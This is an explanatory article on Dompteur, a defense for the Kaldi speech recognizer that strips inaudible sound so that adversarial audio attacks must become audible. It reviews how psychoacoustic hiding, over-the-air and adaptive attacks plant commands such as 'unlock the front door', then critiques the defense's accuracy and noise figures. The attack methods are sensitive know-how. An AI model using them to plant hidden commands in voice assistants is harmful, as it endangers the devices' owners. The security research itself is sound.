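# Dompteur: a defense that forces attacks on speech recognition to become audible

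## Commands hidden in sound, and the origin of the defense

Dompteur, named after the French word for a tamer, is a speech recognizer (a system that turns recorded speech into text) built to withstand a particular kind of tampering. An attacker who knows how a recognizer works can add faint noise to a recording so that people still hear the original words but the machine transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. Dompteur deletes the parts of a recording that people cannot hear or do not need for understanding speech, and transcribes what remains. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) aim to force attackers to add noise that a listener can hear, and do not claim to stop every attack.

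### How Kaldi turns sound into words

Dompteur is built on Kaldi, an open-source speech recognizer from Johns Hopkins University that many research groups use. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019) reverse-engineered part of the firmware of an Amazon Echo and found signs that the device also runs Kaldi internally.

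Kaldi works in three stages. First, it cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, around 20 milliseconds long, and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. The logarithms of these energies are the features. In the second stage, a neural network uses the features to estimate the probability that each English speech sound is present in each frame. The third stage combines these probabilities with a pronunciation dictionary and a statistical model of which words tend to follow which, and returns the most likely sentence.

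Speech recognizers don't process sound much like an ear does. They typically train on recordings with frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, and their first stage passes on energy anywhere in that range, including energy too weak for a person to notice. The network learns from whatever helps it predict the right sounds, so an attacker may be able to influence it with sound that means nothing to a listener.

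An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For speech, write $x$ for the original recording and $y$ for its transcription. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}(x') = y', \qquad y' \neq y,$$

where ASR (automatic speech recognition) stands for the recognizer and $y'$ is the attacker's sentence. In the example that Eisenhofer and colleagues use, a recording of "Play the Beatles" comes out as "Unlock the front door". Because the attacker chooses the output, this is a targeted attack. Merely garbling a transcription is fairly easy, and it gives the attacker much less.

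Attackers find $\delta$ by adapting the method used to train neural networks. Training compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The attack adjusts the recording instead of the parameters, hundreds or thousands of times, until the output matches the attacker's sentence. The calculation uses the network's parameters, so it suits a white-box attacker, who knows the whole system.

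Early attacks on speech recognizers were mostly easy to hear. Some produced bursts of noise that might make a thoughtful listener suspicious. Others used inaudible ultrasound, but the attacker had to tailor the signal to a particular microphone. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that they could hide arbitrary sentences in ordinary recordings. They limited the size of the perturbation, a method borrowed from attacks on images. But standard mathematical measures of that size correlate poorly with what people hear. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a more recent paper on audio attacks, gives this reason for using limits based on hearing instead.

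### What people cannot hear

The hearing threshold is the level below which a sound at a given frequency and moment is inaudible. In a quiet room, it depends only on frequency. The ear is most sensitive in the middle of its range, and very low or very high tones need far more energy to be heard.

Other sounds raise the hearing threshold. Suppose a loudspeaker plays a steady tone at 1 kilohertz and 60 decibels. A much quieter tone at 1.1 kilohertz, audible by itself, becomes inaudible. This effect is called frequency masking. The loud tone raises the threshold at its own frequency and at nearby ones, and the effect fades with distance from 1 kilohertz. In temporal masking, a loud tone hides faint sounds that come shortly before or after it. When the loud tone stops, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover before it can detect a faint sound at the same frequency. The masking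 is weaker just before the loud tone begins, and it occurs because the auditory system takes time to process sound.

Researchers measure masking as a difference between two thresholds. If a sound becomes audible at 10 decibels in silence and at 26 decibels next to a running vacuum cleaner, the vacuum cleaner masks it by 16 decibels.

MP3 compression depends on these effects. The encoder splits a recording into frequency bands, estimates the hearing threshold in each band at each moment, and saves space by removing detail that falls below it. These estimates are rough. Necciari, Laback and colleagues (2016), in *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli*, point out that most masking models are based on experiments with long or broadband sounds, and that simply adding the frequency effect to the time effect, as some algorithms do, clearly disagrees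 with measurements. Listeners also differ, so a computed threshold is a good guess about an average ear. The Bochum attack and Dompteur both rely on such guesses.

### The Bochum attack

Psychoacoustic hiding, which Schönherr and colleagues introduced at a security conference in 2019, uses the same principle as MP3 compression. An MP3 encoder removes detail below the hearing threshold because listeners won't miss it. The attack hides its perturbation below that threshold.

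The attack first finds the best timing for the attacker's sentence. The same words can be spoken fast or slow, and a routine in Kaldi called forced alignment picks the version that fits the existing recording most closely, so that less of the recording has to change. The attack then adjusts the recording step by step as described above, working backward through the neural network and the feature stage to the raw audio. At each step, it compares the perturbation with the hearing threshold of the original recording for every frequency and moment. It scales each adjustment in proportion to the room left below the threshold, down to zero when none is left. A setting called λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

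The restriction makes the attack less accurate. The team measured success by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the attacker's sentence. Without hearing thresholds, Kaldi's word error rate was only 1.43%, but the noise was clearly audible. With thresholds and an overshoot of 20 decibels, the rate rose to 64.29%. Forced alignment lowered it to 36.43% and also reduced the audible part of the noise.

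Those are averages after a fixed 500 steps, and an attacker can keep going. In a further experiment, the team paired random recordings with random target sentences, 100 times for each setting, and counted an attempt as a success only if Kaldi transcribed every word of the target correctly. Success reached 98% for speech with a generous overshoot of 40 decibels, and was 91% in the hardest setting, music with no overshoot. The experiment allowed up to 5,000 steps, but the success rate was already very high by 500, which took less than two minutes for a ten-second recording on a six-core desktop processor. In one of the team's demonstrations, Kaldi transcribes an altered recording of a newsreader-style sentence about United Airlines' assets as an order to deactivate a security camera and unlock the front door.

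The team also had 22 non-native English speakers listen to the samples through headphones in a soundproof chamber and type what they understood. They could replay each sample as often as they liked. Their word error rate was nearly the same on the original recordings (12.59%) and the altered ones (12.61%), and nobody picked up the planted sentences. When the team played the perturbation alone, no listener recognized any speech in it.

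This test measured whether people understood the recording. A second test, of whether they noticed something odd about it, was less favorable to the attacks. Thirty listeners compared altered files directly with the originals and rated the quality of both. Three failed the control checks and were excluded, and the rest usually rated the originals higher. The exception was one recording of birdsong, whose altered versions often scored about as well. The comparison is stricter than real life, where the victim has no clean copy. Still, many of these "inaudible" attacks were already faintly audible to someone listening for them, which matters for judging Dompteur because the defense makes the noise louder.

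Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) reached the same idea at about the same time. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, they attacked Lingvo, a recognizer that converts sound to text with a single neural network. They first found a small perturbation that worked, then adjusted it to fall below the frequency-masking threshold. All their attacks produced the target sentence, so the weakness is not limited to Kaldi's three-stage design.

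### Through the air

In the experiments so far, the attackers fed their files directly into the recognizer, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. This gave them a large advantage, since a voice assistant normally listens to a room, where reflections from walls and furniture can ruin a carefully tuned perturbation.

*IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020; first released in 2019) extended the attack to loudspeakers. A room impulse response records how a room echoes a single click, and a computer can use it to simulate how any file will sound in that room. The attacker usually does not know the room, so Imperio generates simulated rooms, with walls between 2 and 15 meters long and up to a second of reverberation. It draws a new room every ten steps and searches for a perturbation that still works in all of them.

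The attack worked when played aloud, but only modestly. The team made 20 files per setting, played each file five times, and counted those that Kaldi transcribed exactly as the attacker wished. The best result was 5 of 20, without hearing thresholds. With the thresholds on, at most 2 of 20 succeeded. One file worked from outside an office, through an open door. The team argues that an attacker can prepare many files and needs only one that works. But a perturbation strong enough to work after being played in a room is harder to hide, and ten seconds of audio now took about 80 minutes to prepare. The evidence for a hidden attack was much stronger when the attacker could give the recognizer an audio file directly.

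Attacks on newer systems have since used hearing thresholds to hide their changes to the sound. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) does this against Wav2Vec2, a more modern recognizer, using a small portable loudspeaker to play the attack and a laptop's built-in microphone to record it. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies the technique to programs that clean up noisy speech, and tries letting the changes exceed the thresholds by up to 40 decibels, much as the Bochum team did.

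### From attack to defense

MP3 compression should remove a perturbation hidden in the part of the sound that MP3 discards. Schönherr and colleagues tested this on their own attack files in 2019. Compression damaged the planted sentence but did not restore the original one, and Kaldi had not been trained on compressed audio. They doubted that training it on MP3 files would help much, because they assumed this would "only move the vulnerability into the perceptible region" and still leave the network with blind spots.

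Thorsten Eisenhofer, then a doctoral student at Bochum, made that predicted move into audible sound the purpose of the defense. He had some reason to: by the account of Eisenhofer and colleagues, attackers had broken every defense proposed against such attacks, and theoretical work suggested that adversarial examples would always exist. If so, a defense could at least try to control how they sound. Several researchers had already tried to destroy the perturbation by compressing recordings before recognition, but that works only if the attacker does not plan for it. Making the perturbation audible is a more modest aim, and it might still work against an attacker who knows about the defense. The Imperio paper also proposes, in its discussion of countermeasures, that a recognizer should process only sound that people can perceive.

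Lea Schönherr developed the attacks in Dorothea Kolossa's Cognitive Signal Processing group at Ruhr University Bochum, while Thorsten Holz's Chair for System Security, also at Bochum, worked on countermeasures. Schönherr, Kolossa and Holz co-wrote both attack papers and the Dompteur paper, so the people who tested the defense knew the attacks first-hand. They wrote the Dompteur paper with Eisenhofer and Joel Frank, also at Bochum, and Lars Speckemeier of University College London. Funding came from CASA (Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries), a research cluster at Bochum that the German Research Foundation has financed since 2019. Intel also supported the first attack paper. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Ceremonial launch of the new funding phase* (2026), the cluster has about €53 million for a further seven years and now uses the subtitle "Securing the Digital Society".

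The first version of the defense appeared in October 2019, in the Ruhr University Bochum magazine article *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*. Eisenhofer had put an MP3 encoder in front of Kaldi to remove the inaudible parts of every recording before recognition. Kaldi then missed the secret commands unless the attacker moved them into the audible range, where they produced distinct static. Eisenhofer said the aim was for "humans to be able to hear that something is wrong". Ideally, the attacker would have to change a file so much that it sounded more like the planted command than the original. Kaldi still recognized ordinary speech as well as before, provided it had been trained on MP3 files. The article gave no error rates, but Dompteur did in 2021. For that paper, the team replaced the encoder with its own filter and retrained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered speech.

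## How Dompteur filters sound, and what that costs in accuracy

Dompteur keeps Kaldi's three stages and adds two filters. A psychoacoustic filter deletes sound below the estimated hearing threshold, and a band-pass filter deletes the lowest and highest frequencies. Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recognizer on filtered speech so it would learn to work without the deleted parts.

### The psychoacoustic filter

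Like Kaldi's first stage, the filter measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. This gives a grid, S, in which S(n, k) is the sound in frame n at frequency k. A second grid, H, holds the hearing threshold for every frame and frequency. The filter computes H from the recording itself, using the model of hearing in MPEG-1, the 1993 standard that also covers MP3. It then compares the two grids in decibels and builds a mask, M, of zeros and ones:

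$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Finally, it multiplies S by M entry by entry, which leaves components of the sound unchanged where M is one and deletes them where M is zero.

The filter margin, Φ, is a chosen number of decibels added to the threshold to set the limit below which the filter deletes sound. Suppose a component is at 40 decibels and the threshold at that frequency and moment is 35. With Φ = 3, the limit is 38 decibels, so the filter keeps the component. With Φ = 6, the limit is 41, so the filter deletes it, although it is 5 decibels above the threshold and a listener could probably hear it.

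At Φ = 0, the filter deletes only sound at or below the threshold in the model of hearing. At any positive Φ, it also deletes some audible sound. The strongest deleted components have about 16 times the energy of a sound at the threshold at Φ = 12, and about 25 times at Φ = 14. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12 against a white-box attacker, so the recommended version removes some quiet but audible sounds, even though the design started from the idea of ignoring what people cannot hear.

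The mask removes inaudible components but not every inaudible change, because it keeps or deletes each component whole. Suppose the threshold is again 35 decibels and an attacker adds a 30-decibel perturbation to a 60-decibel component of speech. The sum is far above the threshold, so it reaches the network with the attacker's change included. That change is inaudible and alters the component's level by at most about 0.3 decibels.

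### The band-pass filter

The band-pass filter works later, between Kaldi's feature stage and the neural network. It removes all sound below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz, however loud. Eisenhofer and colleagues reason that the human voice lies between roughly 300 and 5,000 hertz, and that frequencies outside that range mainly help an attacker hide noise.

The Dompteur paper cites *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) for that range, but the review argues nearly the opposite. It says that speech researchers neglected sound above 5,000 hertz because telephones worked without it and early instruments could not measure it well, and that nobody had shown it was unimportant to listeners. Most people hear up to about 15,000 hertz, and consonants such as "s" and "f" have significant energy between 5,000 and 10,000 hertz.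 The band-pass filter therefore also removes audible sound, whatever the value of Φ.

Removing sound above 7,000 hertz, Dompteur's upper limit, may matter little for transcription. Monson and colleagues also describe old telephone research in which listeners understood speech with about 95% accuracy when it contained nothing above 4,000 hertz. The resulting measure of intelligibility reached its maximum at 7,000 hertz.

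### Why the team retrained the recognizer

The argument for retraining comes from research on images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that ordinary training rewards a classifier only for right answers. It will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can perceive it. For a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the right label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

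$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker can make. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is non-robust. It helps the classifier on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can use it to mislead the classifier.

To show that classifiers use such features, the team altered photographs very slightly so that a trained classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat. They then labeled the dog "cat" and trained a new classifier on a collection of images made this way. Most of the labels would look wrong to a person. Yet the new classifier correctly identified 63.3% of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. In a stricter version, the team gave each category one fixed wrong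 label, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still scored 43.7%, so the imperceptible changes must have carried real information about the categories.

Another of their experiments is closer to Dompteur. They took a classifier that already resisted attacks and rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that classifier used. Removing information from the training data in this way was enough for ordinary training to produce a classifier with good resistance.

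Eisenhofer and colleagues apply this idea to sound, using a model of human hearing to decide what to remove. This is an analogy because the experiments behind the idea were all on images. Ilyas and colleagues also say that adversarial examples can have other causes, and that another researcher had built some that do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, in which networks store more features than they have neurons for and the features interfere with one another. If causes like this are at work, a recognizer limited to audible sound will still have weaknesses within that sound, as Dompteur's designers expect.

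Most earlier defenses only cleaned the recognizer's input. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner took MP3 compression into account when they computed their attack, and the planted sentences survived it, though with about 15 decibels more distortion. In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020), Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich also trained three recognizers on MP3 files of different quality and a fourth on uncompressed speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues are therefore not quite fair to the Munich team when they present retraining as what separates their own work from such defenses. Compression weakened the Munich team's attacks on all four recognizers without fully restoring the original transcriptions. But those attacks were simple and not designed to get around compression, so the results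 are weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

The filters remove the same sound from a recording whether or not the network was trained on filtered speech, so they limit where an attacker can put noise even without retraining. The clear benefit of retraining is better accuracy, which makes stronger filtering practical.

Dompteur's filters need almost no extra computing time, but the network has to be retrained from scratch. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing network might take less computation, but leave that to future work. Other defenses avoid retraining. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), presented at the same conference as Dompteur, describes a detector that works with any recognizer as it is. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) adds noise to a suspect recording and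 then uses a generative model to recover clean audio. The speech defenses in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, mostly clean or screen the input, or compare several transcriptions.

### Accuracy on ordinary speech

The team trained Kaldi and every version of Dompteur on about 81 hours of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They tested the systems on 333 other utterances, about 42 minutes of audio. Word error rate here compares the transcription with what the speaker said, so lower is better. For each setting, they trained three models and reported the best.

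| Φ (decibels) | Without band-pass | With band-pass (200–7,000 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| No psychoacoustic filter | 5.90% (plain Kaldi) | 5.55% |
| −3 | 6.06% | 5.83% |
| 0 | 6.50% | 6.10% |
| 3 | 6.68% | 6.13% |
| 6 | 6.72% | 6.45% |
| 9 | 6.75% | 6.68% |
| 12 | 7.62% | 7.37% |
| 13 | 7.76% | 7.74% |
| 14 | 8.05% | 7.83% |

With both filters and Φ = 12, Dompteur makes about one more error in every 70 words than plain Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues report an increase of 1.82 percentage points because they compare this setup with the band-pass filter alone. Errors rise steadily with Φ in both columns, so the increase is probably real.

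The apparent benefit of the band-pass filter is much less certain. The team chose the best of each three runs by its score on the test set, which makes all the figures look a little too good. They also tried 36 combinations of lower and upper limits, including no filter, and 5.55% was the lowest error rate among them. Moving the lower limit from 200 to 300 hertz brought the error rate back to 5.90%. At a normal reading pace, 42 minutes of speech is 5,000 to 6,000 words, so the improvement over plain Kaldi is about 20 words. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that band-pass filters might improve speech recognizers in general, but say this needs more research. Their results are better evidence that recognizers can do without much of the spectrum, since the error rate was 5.92% with only the range from 200 to 3,000 hertz.

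Plain Kaldi, in the default configuration the team used, was also not an especially strong recognizer. *wer are we*, a community list of published results, gives an error rate of 5.03% for human transcribers on the same test set. HyperAI's *Speech Recognition On Wsj Eval92* lists a 2.32% result, and Papers With Code 2's *Speech Recognition on WSJ eval92* lists systems that reached 1.3% by 2021. Dompteur's figures don't show whether the same filter would add 1.5 points to a 1.3% error rate, more than doubling it, or add much less.

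The effect of noise is another open question, since people usually read these sentences aloud in much quieter conditions than a kitchen or a car. Andronic and colleagues found that MP3 compression made ordinary noisy speech harder to recognize, raising the share of wrong characters from 32.7% to 51.2% when white noise was 10 decibels weaker than the speech. Their recognizer was trained on uncompressed, noise-free speech, which probably explains part of the loss. But background noise also raises the hearing threshold, so Dompteur's filter would likely delete more of the speech in a noisy room.

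Eisenhofer and colleagues released their code, trained models, and a small set of speech samples. Users can set Φ and both frequency limits, run the attacks, or train new models if they have the *Wall Street Journal* recordings. In November 2021 the team added a standalone version of the psychoacoustic filter that doesn't need Kaldi.

### Whether Dompteur hears as people do

Eisenhofer and colleagues claim that the loss of accuracy is tolerable, and they think Dompteur has learned a better approximation of human hearing. To test the second idea, they swapped the inputs. Plain Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when its input went through the psychoacoustic filter at Φ = 0. Dompteur's error rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% with the psychoacoustic filter switched off. A version of Dompteur without the band-pass filter did slightly better on unfiltered speech than on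 filtered speech, at 6.20% against 6.50%. The team concludes that Kaldi relies on inaudible sound and Dompteur does not.

Kaldi's drop is weak evidence for this, because recognizers tend to do worse on any kind of input they were not trained on. *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training* (Narayanan, Misra and colleagues at Google, 2018) reports that one recognizer's error rate rose from 10.5% to 13.6% on heavily compressed MP3 audio. Another recognizer, trained with compressed audio, had an error rate of 10.0% without compression and 10.6% with it. The pattern is almost the same as in the Dompteur test, and a mismatch between training and test audio explains it. *Multi-channel Acoustic Modeling using Mixed Bitrate OPUS Compression* (2020) reports that training on matching audio halved the loss in accuracy from compression at one common setting.

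The holes that the filter leaves in the spectrum may also cause Kaldi to make errors, even if the removed sound carried no useful information. Kaldi's features are logarithms, so a hole can produce an extremely low value of a kind that ordinary recordings rarely contain. Such holes are a known source of errors in recognizing MP3 speech.

Dompteur's own result is more persuasive. Google's second recognizer had trained on both kinds of audio, but Dompteur had trained only on filtered speech and still lost just 0.23 points without the psychoacoustic filter. It seems fairly insensitive to the faint sound that the filter normally removes. However, giving Dompteur unfiltered speech may be an easier test than giving Kaldi filtered speech. Faint sounds fill the holes left by the filter with values between near-silence and loud speech, both of which were in Dompteur's training data, whereas the holes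 may have been unlike anything in Kaldi's. A useful control would be to delete the same amount of sound without regard to what people can hear, retrain, and swap the inputs again, but Eisenhofer and colleagues don't report one.

Ignoring inaudible sound is only a small part of hearing as people do. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), people still caught 80% of the key words when background noise was as loud as the speech, while a modern recognizer performed at or barely above chance on most of the paper's listening tasks. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) describes timing changes that helped second-language listeners with difficult words but barely helped Whisper, a widely used recognizer. Slowing the speech throughout helped Whisper most. Dompteur's filters address neither difference. A direct test would have people and machines transcribe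 the same difficult recordings, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) did with 20 listeners and speech damaged by noise and by noise-removal software, but Eisenhofer and colleagues compared Dompteur only with Kaldi.

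## The attack built to defeat Dompteur

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested Dompteur against a white-box attacker who knows both filters, every parameter of the neural network, and the training data. The attacker chooses a target sentence and may change the recording as much as necessary to get that sentence transcribed. The altered files go straight into the recognizer, so loudspeakers and room acoustics don't distort them.

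The team gave the attacker full knowledge of the system because secrecy is poor protection. Attackers can build an approximate copy of a hidden system, attack the copy with white-box methods, and use the results on the original. The team also set no limit on the perturbation, because any limit would be artificial. An attacker can always replace the recording with one of somebody speaking the command, which a recognizer can't reject without also rejecting real commands. The team therefore expected some attacks to succeed.

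### Why a new defense needs a new attack

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. Dompteur shows why older attacks are not enough to test a defense. The Dompteur team ran the 2019 Bochum attack against it, with psychoacoustic hiding switched on. As they expected, every attempt failed, because that attack puts its noise exactly where Dompteur's filter deletes sound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such tests "of very limited utility". Claiming that a defense is secure means claiming that no attack works, so a single success refutes the claim, while failed attacks support it only to the extent that someone tried hard to make them succeed.

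Designers who do write adaptive attacks often write weak ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defenses, almost all of which came with an adaptive attack, and got around all thirteen. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the designers' own.

One of the thirteen defenses resembles Dompteur. It keeps only the strongest frequency components of an image. Its designers trained the classifier on images filtered this way but had not tried an adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the filter in their calculation, they fooled the classifier by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended classifier.

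Another of the thirteen defenses protects speech recognizers. It transcribes part of a recording separately and raises an alarm if the result doesn't match the transcription of the whole. The designers' adaptive attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. Tramèr and colleagues were confident that those attacks were flawed, because enough noise must eventually work. Their own attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 units without the defense.

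The standard is much the same today. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that even resistance to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigor. They say that for this classic kind of attack, an evaluator only has to make sure that the gradient, which guides the attack, is smooth and leads to adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three of these papers, so they are hardly independent opinions, but the approach has a good record of finding broken defenses.

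### How the attack handles the filters

The team extended the 2019 attack, without its hiding step, to take both filters into account. At each step, the attack computes the gradient, which gives, for each component of the sound, how a small change would affect the error. Write $\nabla_T$ for the gradient after the psychoacoustic filter and $\nabla_S$ for the gradient before it. The attack multiplies the first by the filter's mask of zeros and ones, entry by entry:

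$$\nabla_S = \nabla_T \odot M$$

The attack also sets the gradient to zero outside the band-pass filter's range, so it doesn't add sound that Dompteur will delete.

This is exactly right for small changes. If a component lies 5 decibels below the filter's limit, making it 1 decibel louder has no effect, but making it 6 decibels louder restores the whole component, and the gradient doesn't reflect this. The formula also treats the mask as fixed, although the filter computes it from the recording. When the attacker makes one component louder, the hearing threshold rises around it, and the filter may delete a neighboring component that the attack was using.

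The code that Eisenhofer and colleagues released deals with part of this problem by recalculating the hearing thresholds after a set number of steps, so the attack can work with an updated mask. The attack still has no information about which deleted components would be worth restoring.

### How the team measured noise

An attack counted as a success only if the recognizer transcribed every word of the target correctly. To measure the noise, the team used the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the original recording $x$ with that of the perturbation $\delta$:

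$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{seg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} 10\,\log_{10}\frac{E_i(x)}{E_i(\delta)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of segments, each 16 milliseconds (256 samples) long, and $E_i$ is the energy in segment $i$, the sum of its squared samples. A lower ratio means noisier audio. In a single segment, 10 decibels means the original has ten times the energy of the perturbation, 0 means they are equal, and −10 means the perturbation has ten times the energy of the original.

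Because the formula averages decibels, a quiet segment counts as much as a loud one, and noise in a pause lowers the ratio sharply. The formula also doesn't account for frequency, so noise that a loud vowel masks counts the same as equally strong noise that it doesn't mask. The team uses the ratio only to approximate what people perceive, and also ran a listening test.

### Results on speech

The main test used 50 spoken sentences of about five seconds each and a single target, "send secret financial report". The team deliberately made the attacker's task easy. The target requires about 4.8 speech sounds per second, and in a separate test at Φ = 0, the noise grew with this rate until leveling off at about 12 sounds per second.

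Each attack ran for up to 2,000 steps at four learning rates (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1), which set how far a step changes the recording. The published results list 0.01 instead of 0.1, apparently a misprint. For each recording, the team kept the successful attack with the least noise.

| System attacked | Successes out of 50 | Mean ratio (decibels) | Least noisy success (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
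| Kaldi, without hiding | 50 | 5.80 | 14.44 |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 37 | 8.71 | 18.50 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 | 10.63 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 | 8.31 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 | 5.53 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 | 3.23 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 | −13.56 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.71 | −11.73 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | none | none |

At Φ = 0, the filter removes only sound that is inaudible according to the hearing model, and Dompteur hinders the attacker little. All 50 attacks succeeded. They were only 2.44 decibels noisier than unhidden attacks on plain Kaldi, though 5.35 decibels noisier than hidden ones. The signal-to-noise ratio may understate the difference a listener would notice, since it counts hidden noise that people can't hear. But most of the added noise appears only when the filter also removes audible sound.

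Individual attacks also varied a lot around these averages. An attacker who can choose the recording cares about the best attack, shown in the last column. At Φ = 9, the best attack was about as clean as the average attack at Φ = 0.

### Where the 24 decibels come from

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 decibels of noise on average. This is the difference between the mean for hidden attacks on plain Kaldi and the mean for attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 12:

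$$8.71 - (-15.62) = 24.33$$

The first number is an average over 37 successful attacks, but the second is very unstable because it averages only two, at −13.56 and −17.69 decibels. At Φ = 13, where the filter deletes more, the two successful attacks were about 2 decibels cleaner. The team also says the perturbations had ten times the energy of the original on average, but −15.62 decibels corresponds to about 36 times.

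The comparison also depends on the learning rate. Both successes at Φ = 12 came at the two highest rates, which produce a lot of noise on any system. At a rate of 1, even the unhidden attacks on plain Kaldi averaged −13.68 decibels, noisier than the averages for Dompteur at every Φ up to 9. The gap between each success at Φ = 12 and unhidden attacks on Kaldi at the same rate is 4 to 5 decibels. The published gap, which uses the best rate for each recording, is 21.42 decibels. Against hidden attacks, the gap at equal rates is about 15 decibels instead of 24.33.

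The published comparison is still fair to the attacker in one respect, because every attempt at a lower rate failed at Φ = 12 and this attack had to use the higher, noisier rates. But an attacker could first find a noisy attack that succeeds and then reduce the noise. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard speech attack that does this by lowering the permitted distortion by 10% after each success and trying again. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe no such stage in their adaptive attack, so their figures show how much noise was enough for an attack, and a better attack might need less.

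The result at Φ = 6 is a more reliable measure of the filter's effect because it is based on 46 successes. The gap to the hidden attacks on Kaldi is 13.42 decibels, which is still a large increase, although it also depends on the search the team used.

### Music, birdsong and the band-pass filter

An attacker doesn't have to start from speech, so the team repeated the test with recordings of birdsong and music.

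| System attacked | Birdsong: successes out of 50 | Birdsong: mean ratio (decibels) | Music: successes out of 50 | Music: mean ratio (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without hiding | 50 | 11.83 | 45 | 23.26 |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 5 | 17.76 | 3 | 28.06 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 9.58 | 50 | 26.35 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 31 | −2.15 | 45 | 16.03 |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 5 | −12.25 | 3 | 1.94 |

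On music, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0 were 3.09 decibels cleaner than unhidden attacks on plain Kaldi, and more of them succeeded. By these measures, the defense made the attack slightly easier. The team points out that signal-to-noise ratios are generally higher for music than for speech because its loudness varies more, and says that the altered music files sound about as distorted as the others. But the variation in loudness doesn't explain why Dompteur did worse than Kaldi, since both were attacked with music.

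At Φ = 12 the noise rises steeply again, by 24.08 decibels for birdsong and 21.32 for music. These figures use the unhidden attacks on Kaldi as their baseline, whereas the 24.33 decibels for speech uses the hidden ones. They also come from only five successful attacks for birdsong and three for music.

The hidden attacks on plain Kaldi did no better, with the same five and three successes. This is surprising, because the 2019 attack succeeded in 91% of trials even with music, its hardest setting. The earlier experiment allowed more steps and used different target sentences, but Eisenhofer and colleagues don't explain the gap. Their hidden attack may have been weaker than the best one available.

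The team also switched off the psychoacoustic filter and attacked six versions that had only a band-pass filter, using 20 recordings and up to 1,000 steps. The mean ratio stayed between 7.27 and 8.45 decibels for all six because the attack moved its noise into the remaining frequencies. It succeeded on only 11 or 12 of the 20 recordings when the upper limit was 3,000 hertz, but on at least 17 with the wider filters. None of the six used the 200 to 7,000 hertz filter from the main test. Still, it seems clear that a band-pass filter alone doesn't force an attacker to make much noise.

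### What the failed attacks mean

At Φ = 14 every attack failed. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that this setting completely prevents adversarial examples, but add that they tried only 50 recordings and that other recordings might work. Even if no better attack exists, zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%.

The more serious problem is that successful perturbations certainly exist. Let $c$ be a recording of someone saying "send secret financial report" that Dompteur transcribes correctly. The attacker can choose

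$$\delta = c - x, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad x + \delta = c.$$

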